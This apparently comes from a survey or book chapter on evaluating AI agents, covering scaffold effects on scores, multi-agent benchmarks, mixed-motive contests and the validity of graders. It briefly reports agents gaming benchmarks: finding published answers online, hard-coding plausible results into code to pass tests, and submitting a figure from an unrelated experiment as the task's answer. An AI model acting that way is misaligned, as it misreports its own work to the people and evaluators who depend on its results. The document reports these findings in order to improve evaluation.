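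Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 include ties. The evidence that more reasoning does harm is also weak because the "high" setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, and one task on a 50-task benchmark is worth two percentage points. The result is still a good reason to test the cheaper setting first.

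*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, covers 23 agents, whose scores correlated strongly with cost (a rank correlation of 0.80). But higher effort settings did not improve every model's score, and Claude Opus 5.5 at its "high" setting reached 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost.

In HAL, specialised scaffolds usually outperformed the generalist one. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but the generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

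To show how much a scaffold can affect cost, the paper compares GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Their scores were about two points apart. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, the comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold cost gap is due to the scaffold.

### What the logs revealed

HAL's team also used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches agents' trajectories for behaviour that a researcher has described. The main analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. People then checked a sample of the flagged cases, which shows how often a flag was right but not how many cases Docent missed.

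Some runs counted as successes even though the agent had not solved the task. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests.

Failures varied even more, yet a web agent that gives up and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero. In the flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card, which is far worse for a customer than a refusal.

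Other failures were partly due to the set-up. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find the answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore put an explanation in the answer field, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

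The most expensive discovery was that the prompt of a scaffold from τ-bench's official code contained worked examples taken from the benchmark itself. The scores alone had not revealed the problem, and Kapoor and colleagues noticed it only after they had paid for the runs. They then removed the scaffold from their analysis.

Two behaviors seen in the logs may also help agents succeed. Agents that corrected an error partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to. These are only correlations, and easy tasks could produce them, because errors on those tasks are easier to recover from and more turns are left for checking.

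HAL's website now lists 26,597 attempts on the same nine benchmarks. The team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, and the leading entries are all models from 2025. The logs are still available, but encrypted so that automated programs can't collect the tasks and answers. HAL is still useful for studying agents, but not for choosing between the models of late 2026.

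### From first place to last

HAL's design assumed that one scaffold could serve many models reasonably well, but that assumption failed on CORE-Bench Hard within two months. The HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, raised the score to 78%, and fixing the faulty tasks raised it to 95%.

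Three other Claude models also ran in both scaffolds. The scores here are from before the corrections.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is first in one column and last in the other, but its own score falls by only four tasks out of 45, which could be chance. Opus 4.5 gains 16 tasks, which is much too large a difference to be chance. It also cost less to run with Claude Code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $168.99 for the run with CORE-Agent, and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists $87.16 for the run with Claude Code.

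The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

A later experiment makes the second explanation less likely. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark, released it as CORE-Bench v1.1 with 39 tasks, and ran three models in several scaffolds. "Developer's scaffold" in the table means Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4. The reasoning settings differ somewhat between columns.

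| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two Claude models, got a perfect score with CORE-Agent, almost 49 points higher than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 got 37 of the 39 tasks right in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. When each model runs in its own developer's scaffold, GPT-5.4 is ahead by one task, which someone who tested only with CORE-Agent would miss.

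The logs show part of what went wrong. CORE-Agent gives the model a tool for reading images, and GPT-5.4 read figures as images in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. Reading figures this way worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but succeeded only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and used it as a fallback.

In one task, the agent had to run a classification program and report its accuracy. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty because its links pointed to a directory that didn't exist. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 found similar broken links in the same scaffold, replaced them and got the task right. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 could run the program. When the program crashed, GPT-5.4 changed one setting and finished the task.

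Two scaffolds can also produce the same score while succeeding on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the best scaffold for each task would have raised its score to 100%. That figure overstates what a user could achieve, because choosing this way requires knowing the outcomes in advance. Running one scaffold three times and counting the best attempt at each task would also raise the score.

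### How much scaffolds matter in 2026

Many papers published in 2026 report that a model's score depends on its scaffold, which they usually call a harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the lower-scoring scaffold used 256.9 million input tokens and the higher-scoring one 3.9 million. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap for the same model on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where it scored 45.9% in the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

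Many of these comparisons don't control for chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, a difference of only four tasks. When the researchers repeated one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score moved by two tasks.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made such reruns the centre of their experiment. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems in real software projects. On its 45 hardest tasks, they counted how many outcomes changed between two runs:

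| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On this measure, switching between these scaffolds changed the results no more than rerunning the same one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks with each of the three scaffolds. Liu and Han also compared the scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks, using four of the models, and could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

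There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points on the larger set, probably because of a limit on reply length. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

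These findings can be reconciled with the 44-point gap on CORE-Bench. Liu and Han compared three mature coding products on the kind of work they were built for, whereas CORE-Agent is a research scaffold that GPT-5.4 used badly. How a scaffold is connected to the benchmark can matter just as much. Liu and Han mention a scaffold in *Claw-SWE-bench* that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A good scaffold probably adds only a few points over another good one, but a poor match can halve a model's score.

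Large differences between models may well persist when the scaffold changes, but a lead of a few points shouldn't be expected to. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in their developers' own scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations on three benchmarks, found that rankings changed with the scaffold. The best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek also depended on the benchmark, although openJiuwen was best for Kimi on all three.

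### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

A benchmark's designers can put every model in the same scaffold or give each model the one that works best for it. Both choices are reasonable because they suit different purposes. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which researchers want to know whether a change in training improved a model, from downstream evaluation, in which someone is deciding what to buy.

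A fixed scaffold suits researchers because, as with HELM's fixed prompts, developers can't gain by tuning it. It also costs less, since adding a model takes only one set of runs. But no scaffold is neutral. Using CORE-Agent with everything else held constant still gave a very misleading comparison of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A fixed scaffold measures only how well each model works in that scaffold, rather than how good the model is overall.

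The remedy is to test models with several scaffolds and report how much their rankings change. Using HAL's data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of rankings is 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1 for model–scaffold pairs, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone, depending on the benchmark. Adding tasks while keeping the same scaffolds would make the model rankings only slightly more reliable.

Testing each model with its best scaffold suits buyers, who can choose their own scaffold and have no reason to pick a worse one. It also accounts for developers increasingly training models to work with their own products. But a high score may then reflect the effort put into the scaffold, and a developer with a large engineering team has an advantage over one that releases only a model.

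Reporting only a model's best score across several scaffolds also inflates the result by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 45 tasks, whichever of three scaffolds it uses. Each run's score has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so the best of the three scores will average about 56% rather than 50%. The inflation grows as a developer tries more scaffolds. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a split of this kind to measure the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model.

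For a buyer, the best-scaffold design is the more useful of the two if the results name the scaffold and give the cost. Cost may even determine which scaffold to choose. When Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

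## Comparing groups of agents with single agents, 2025 and 2026

A scaffold can also run several agents at once and have them divide a task or debate an answer. Equal budgets make the comparison with a single agent fairer, but a score for the finished task doesn't show what each agent contributed.

When a grader accepts a report written by three agents, the grade doesn't show whether one agent did all the work while the other two sent messages about it. An evaluation of a team should therefore also record what each agent contributed, how many messages and tokens the agents used, and whether they caught one another's mistakes or built on them.

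A single score for the group is enough when all the agents have the same goal. When a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent, a single score doesn't show how they split the gains, which is the most important result. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a sale at either $80 or $62 is a successful deal with a combined gain of $40. But the seller gains $20 from the first and only $2 from the second. Tests of agents with differing goals have to report how each party fares, which depends on who the other party is.

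### MultiAgentBench's milestones

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of agents in six scenarios. In four, the agents work together to write a research proposal, build structures in the game Minecraft, find the causes of a database fault or develop software. In the other two, the agents have conflicting goals as they bargain or play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them.

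The agents have different roles, such as project manager or technical specialist, and the benchmark controls which agents can communicate with each other. In a star, one planner assigns all the work and collects the results. A tree adds more planners between the top one and the agents that do the work. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next, and in a graph the agents communicate directly with one another.

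Each task has several milestones. A language model follows the work, notes when the team reaches a milestone and credits the agents who contributed. With N agents, M milestones and nⱼ milestones credited to agent j, the team's "key performance indicator" is

KPI = (1 / NM) Σⱼ nⱼ

If three agents get credit for four, two and none of five milestones, the KPI is 6/15, or 0.4.

This formula gives a team a lower score for dividing its work. If every milestone has exactly one contributor, the credits add up to M and the KPI is 1/N, however good the work. A single agent that reaches every milestone scores 1, while seven agents that split the same milestones between them score 0.14. Zhu and colleagues tested one, three, five and seven agents on 20 research tasks and found that the KPI fell as the team grew. They attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating, but the formula probably accounts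 for some of the fall. The score for the finished proposals rose gradually over the same range, though the larger teams presumably used more tokens.

MultiAgentBench gives a task score for the final result and a coordination score for teamwork. Fixed rules produce the task score in four scenarios, and a language model grades the research proposals and the bargaining. For the coordination score, a language model rates the team's communication and planning on a five-point scale. Multiplying the average of these ratings by 20 gives a score out of 100.

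In the coding scenario, these two scores put the five models in exactly opposite orders:

| Model | Task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 76.2 |

Before rounding, Llama 3.1 8B is slightly ahead of the 70B version on coordination. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score, 75.0, but the worst task score, 0.21. The paper nevertheless calls the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because, it says, one model came first on both in three scenarios. Its results show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf.

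A capable model may need less discussion to complete the task, or the judge may give higher scores to conversations that sound well organised. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only in Werewolf, over 60 games or parts of games. Most of the averages were close, but people gave GPT-4o mini 3.61 for communication and the judge gave it 3.00. A high coordination score is therefore weak evidence that a team works well, unless its task score is also high.

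GPT-4o mini had the highest average task score because it scored 33.6 in Minecraft, where no other model reached 10. Without that scenario, Llama 3.1 70B would lead with an average of 57.6, compared with 56.6 for GPT-4o mini.

The communication structure also mattered. In the research scenario, the graph had the best task score and used the fewest tokens, with the star close behind on task score. The tree had the worst task score and used many tokens. Zhu and colleagues also tried four ways of planning under a central planner. Planning by group discussion came last on every measure. These findings come from small or ageing models and one scenario, so they may not hold for the models of late 2026. *AgentWorld* (2026) is a newer benchmark for collaboration over longer tasks.

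### Why groups fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which draws on more than 200 trajectories, or records of agents at work, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six expert annotators used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a list.

The result was 14 kinds of failure in three classes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these shares:

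| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions or repeats a step |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 21.30% | No agent checks the result properly |

Cemri and colleagues later revised their paper, so somewhat different shares are also in circulation.

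People who label the same trajectories will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high. Two annotators would get that value if they agreed on 94% of cases where chance would give 50%, since 0.44/0.5 is 0.88. But the team refined the definitions over several rounds to reach this agreement, so people new to the taxonomy might agree less often.

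Only misalignment between agents requires more than one agent. A single agent can also disobey instructions, repeat itself or submit unchecked work, as AgentBench's models often did. So up to 63% of the failures might have happened with only one agent.

Multi-agent systems sometimes fail because of formatting errors rather than poor teamwork or reasoning. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, includes AgentVerse, in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Comparing AgentVerse with a single agent would therefore partly measure how well the model can follow the list format.

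Other errors arise from the way agents influence one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which a group estimated a probability poorly. In the first, the agents criticised each other's views until the correct minority view disappeared. In the second, an early agent in a chain passed on weak evidence, and later agents turned it into a confident estimate without checking it. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint. The final answers alone would not have shown these causes.

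*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such faults only in multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer, so their frequency isn't enough to show that they cause failure. If agents ignore each other just as often in successful runs, fixing this may not help much.

### Five ways to organise the same work

The largest controlled comparison is the one by Kim and colleagues, who kept the tools and task prompts the same and changed how the agents were organised. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of group:

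- In an **independent** group, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a **centralised** group, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they send back.
- In a **decentralised** group, three agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus or run out of rounds.
- A **hybrid** group has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

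Across six benchmarks, this gave 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark (one model was withdrawn before the last two). The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group reported | Worst group reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
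| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

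Groups of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. This average isn't very useful because it combines a large gain in finance with a large loss in crafting.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task can be divided into independent parts. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news and regulatory announcements, another the company's official filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe takes one step to look up and every agent can already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do.

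The explanation is convincing for these two benchmarks but less convincing as a general rule, because Kim and colleagues give Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42. The two differ in "decomposability", which the researchers judged by looking at the tasks and the results. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per combination, with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so their small average differences are weak evidence.

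### The 45% rule and the 17-fold errors

Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, which they call their most robust result. This is one of two findings in the paper that need some care when quoted.

The 45% rule comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from features of the language model, task and group. One term covers the single agent's score. Another expresses the rule by covering how the effect of adding agents changes as that score rises. When the researchers allowed for their data coming from only six benchmarks, the term for the rule was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term for the single agent's score remained significant (p = 0.004), but it only shows that tasks which are easy for one agent also tend to be easy for groups.

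The rule also gave the right answer in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on the two software benchmarks. But decentralised groups did better than single agents on WorkBench, even though single agents already scored 62.9%. The 45% figure seems reasonable as a warning that groups have less to add when one agent does well, but not as a cut-off.

The paper also reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. This measure uses the tokens in the trajectories to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't show that independent groups fail 17 times as often, and counting failed tasks gives a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The measure also had no significant effect on success in the regression.

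Agents did leave out less when they could check one another's work. Single agents omitted something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of their reasoning. An orchestrator cut this to 8.3% and debate to 11.2%, while independent groups, whose agents cannot correct each other, stayed at 24.1%. But agents in hybrid groups misunderstood messages or failed to coordinate in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

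Kim and colleagues then tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. Their regression had correctly predicted the best organisation for 87% of the held-out combinations from the original experiment, but for the newer models it predicted hybrid groups every time, and hybrid was never the best. Single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34% respectively, and the best groups scored 48%, 50% and 48%. Groups still seemed to help the two Gemini models, though taking the best of four groups somewhat inflates their scores, just as taking the best of several scaffolds does.

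### Whether the budgets were equal

The experiment's value depends on whether groups and single agents had the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and gave the single agent more steps to make up for working alone.

Their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps. A decentralised group could take 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds. A centralised group could take 45, not counting the orchestrator's steps. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns, decentralised groups 26.1, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3.

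The paper also reports that single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralised groups. Success rates were nearly the same, 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for centralised groups, so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the researchers matched only the tokens that agents spent on reasoning, and messages between agents used additional tokens.

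If so, the losses are more convincing than the gains. Groups did worse at crafting even though they probably had more computation, which is strong evidence against using them there. In finance, some of the 80.8% gain may have come from the additional tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how a single agent would have done with three times as many.

### Anthropic's research system

The same question applies to the best-known success of a group. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the design behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent splits the user's question into parts and gives them to subagents, which search the web at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information technology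 companies in the S&P 500, the group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of multi-agent systems to computation, writing that they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

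The post doesn't report how Opus 4 alone would have done with four times its usual budget. The 80% figure suggests it would have done better, but that figure is only a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't say which runs it compared. More agents searching the web also have more chances to come across a published answer.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had been sceptical of multi-agent systems because one carefully written prompt can usually get something useful done. He wrote that Anthropic's post had changed his mind. The post is good evidence that a group of agents can be worth building, but not that a single agent would have achieved less with the same number of tokens.

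### Four agents, or one agent with four times the budget

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, and one agent always solves 40 of them, solves another 40 with probability 0.25 per attempt, and never solves the last 20. With one attempt per task, it solves 40 + 40 × 0.25 = 50 tasks on average, and each attempt uses 100,000 tokens.

A team of four such agents shares each task, and each member may use up to 100,000 tokens. The team solves 62 tasks, 12 more than the single agent.

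Now the single agent also gets 400,000 tokens and uses them for up to four independent attempts at each task. Software tests identify any attempt that works. The chance of solving each of the middle 40 tasks rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68, and the expected total is 40 + 40 × 0.68, or about 67.

| Set-up | Token limit per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 100,000 | 50 |
| Team of four | 400,000 | 62 |
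| One agent, up to four attempts | 400,000 | 67 |

The single agent also stops as soon as an attempt passes the tests. It makes one attempt on each easy task, an average of 2.7 on the middle ones and four on the impossible ones. That comes to about 229,000 tokens per task, a little over half its limit.

As with the retrying agents on HumanEval, the result depends on having tests. If the agent has to pick one of its attempts at random, it solves only 50 tasks, and the team of four solves more. Programming tasks often come with tests, but questions such as which companies to invest in do not, so the case for using groups may be stronger in open-ended research.

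A single agent can also make only limited use of a larger budget. Anthropic's lead agent has to save its plan elsewhere because its history gets cut off at 200,000 tokens. Each subagent has its own history, so together they can read far more than one agent's history can hold. A single agent could write notes and start afresh, but it would have to decide what to keep, which is much the same problem as deciding what to put in a message to another agent.

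Speed is another reason to use a group. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Someone who needs an answer within five minutes might reasonably pay four times as much for it. An equal-token comparison is the right test of whether dividing the work makes better use of computation, but it doesn't measure the time saved.

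Anthropic describes groups of agents as a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same information or depend heavily on each other's work. In 2025 it put most programming in this category. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that groups did slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified.

### Larger teams

Most of these groups have three to five agents. Kim and colleagues also tried up to nine with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five in centralised groups. From their smaller groups they estimate that a group of n agents takes

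T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

turns in total. For ten agents this gives 157 turns, about 22 times as many as a single agent needs. The formula fits the averages well, but they come from groups of at most four agents, so the figure for ten is a rough guess.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) added agents to teams that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. The paper treats team sizes around eight as efficient.

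But tokens per agent is an odd thing to minimise. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the larger team looks more efficient, but the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000. In the experiments, too, the total kept rising as teams grew beyond the efficient range. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure whether eight agents built a better application or built it sooner, which a company would want to know.

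Teams can also become large by accident. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. The engineers addressed this by adding rules to the prompt, such as using one agent to find a fact and more than ten only for complex research.

### Agents with different goals

In many of the situations where agents will meet, their interests will partly align and partly conflict. Economists call these situations mixed-motive. Two merchants both want a deal, but each wants a better price. Workers on strike all gain if the strike succeeds, but each would rather keep earning in the meantime.

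The Concordia Contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference tested language-model agents in situations of this kind. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe its five settings in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Besides the haggling merchants and the strike, these include friends choosing a pub, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

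All the agents used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 competing teams supplied only the scaffolds. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. In resident scenarios, most of the characters were copies of the agent under test. In visitor scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to deal with the other characters' habits. An agent that does well as a resident by cooperating with its own copies can do badly as a visitor if it doesn't notice how the others behave.

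The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 points.

Several competitors reported much higher scores in practice than in the final, so they had probably fitted their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the situation, so the scores understate what the models of late 2026 could do. The drop from practice to final is still a good reason to test agents with new partners.

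### Why the partners matter

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and by three methods based on voting. The same three agents came out on top each time, so the choice of formula didn't affect which agents led. They might not have led with other partners.

A small calculation with the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Agent P always defects. Agent Q cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. Over ten rounds they score:

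| Partner | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Copies the last move | 14 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 |

If a share x of a benchmark's partners always cooperate and the rest copy, P averages 50x + 14(1 − x) and Q averages 30. P is ahead when x is greater than 16/36, or about 44%. P, the ruthless agent, would therefore rank first if half the partners always cooperated, but second if only a third did.

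Concordia's organisers partly avoid this by scoring agents on mutual gains and by including some uncooperative characters. They still had to decide how many cooperative and uncooperative characters to include.

In MultiAgentBench's Werewolf games, GPT-4o always plays the werewolves, and only the villagers are scored. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same opponent, but the scores only reflect play against GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B had a task score of 36.3, against 19.8 for the next model, but a different opponent might deceive it more easily. The villagers also lost some games through their own mistakes. In one, the seer, who can learn other players' identities, withheld that information for too long.

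The choice of models also affects how well cooperative teams perform. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-5 nano. A centralised all-GPT-5 group scored 34%. The score fell to 19% when GPT-5 nano searched under a GPT-5 orchestrator, and to 21% when the roles were reversed. In a debate, however, two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano scored 56%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents. Six points on 100 tasks may be chance, but the weaker model evidently did far less harm in the debate than in the centralised groups. A benchmark that tried only one of these arrangements would mislead readers about how well GPT-5 works with weaker models.

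*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private, and compares its list of failures with MAST. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't happen when each agent keeps its own history. New failures also occur, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs. MAST has no equivalent of this failure because the groups it was based on shared an orchestrator and a workspace.

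## Whether tasks and graders measure what they claim to, 2025 and 2026

The comparisons so far assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. If they aren't, equal budgets and identical scaffolds don't make a comparison fair. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, used it to audit ten widely used benchmarks, and found faults in all ten. Later audits have covered many more benchmarks and show that some scores are too high and others too low.

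### Two equivalences

Let C mean that an agent has the ability a benchmark claims to measure, S that it did the task, and P that the grader reported success. Zhu and colleagues require

C ⇔ S and S ⇔ P

The first equivalence is task validity and the second is outcome validity. Each can fail in two directions:

| What goes wrong | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without the ability succeeds | Too high | The correct answers are in files the agent can open |
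| An agent with the ability can't succeed | Too low | The agent has to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery |
| The grader accepts wrong work | Too high | The tests miss a case that the agent's program gets wrong |
| The grader rejects correct work | Too low | A text comparison fails a right answer in different words |

C ⇔ S is too strict if taken literally, because a capable agent sometimes fails by chance. A sensible reading is that whether an agent can do the task should depend only on whether it has the ability.

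Ten items on the checklist concern tasks. Designers should, for example, specify software versions, clear leftover data between tasks, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and supply a program that solves each task. They should also look for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

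The items for graders depend on the grading method. A text comparison should accept equivalent wording but not a reply that lists every possible answer. A check of the environment's final state should accept every state a successful agent could produce and also look for damage elsewhere. Designers who use a language model as a judge should measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

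Thirteen more items cover reporting, since designers can't remove every flaw. They should publish their code, keep some tasks private, estimate how much known flaws affect scores, and report statistical uncertainty. They should also report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

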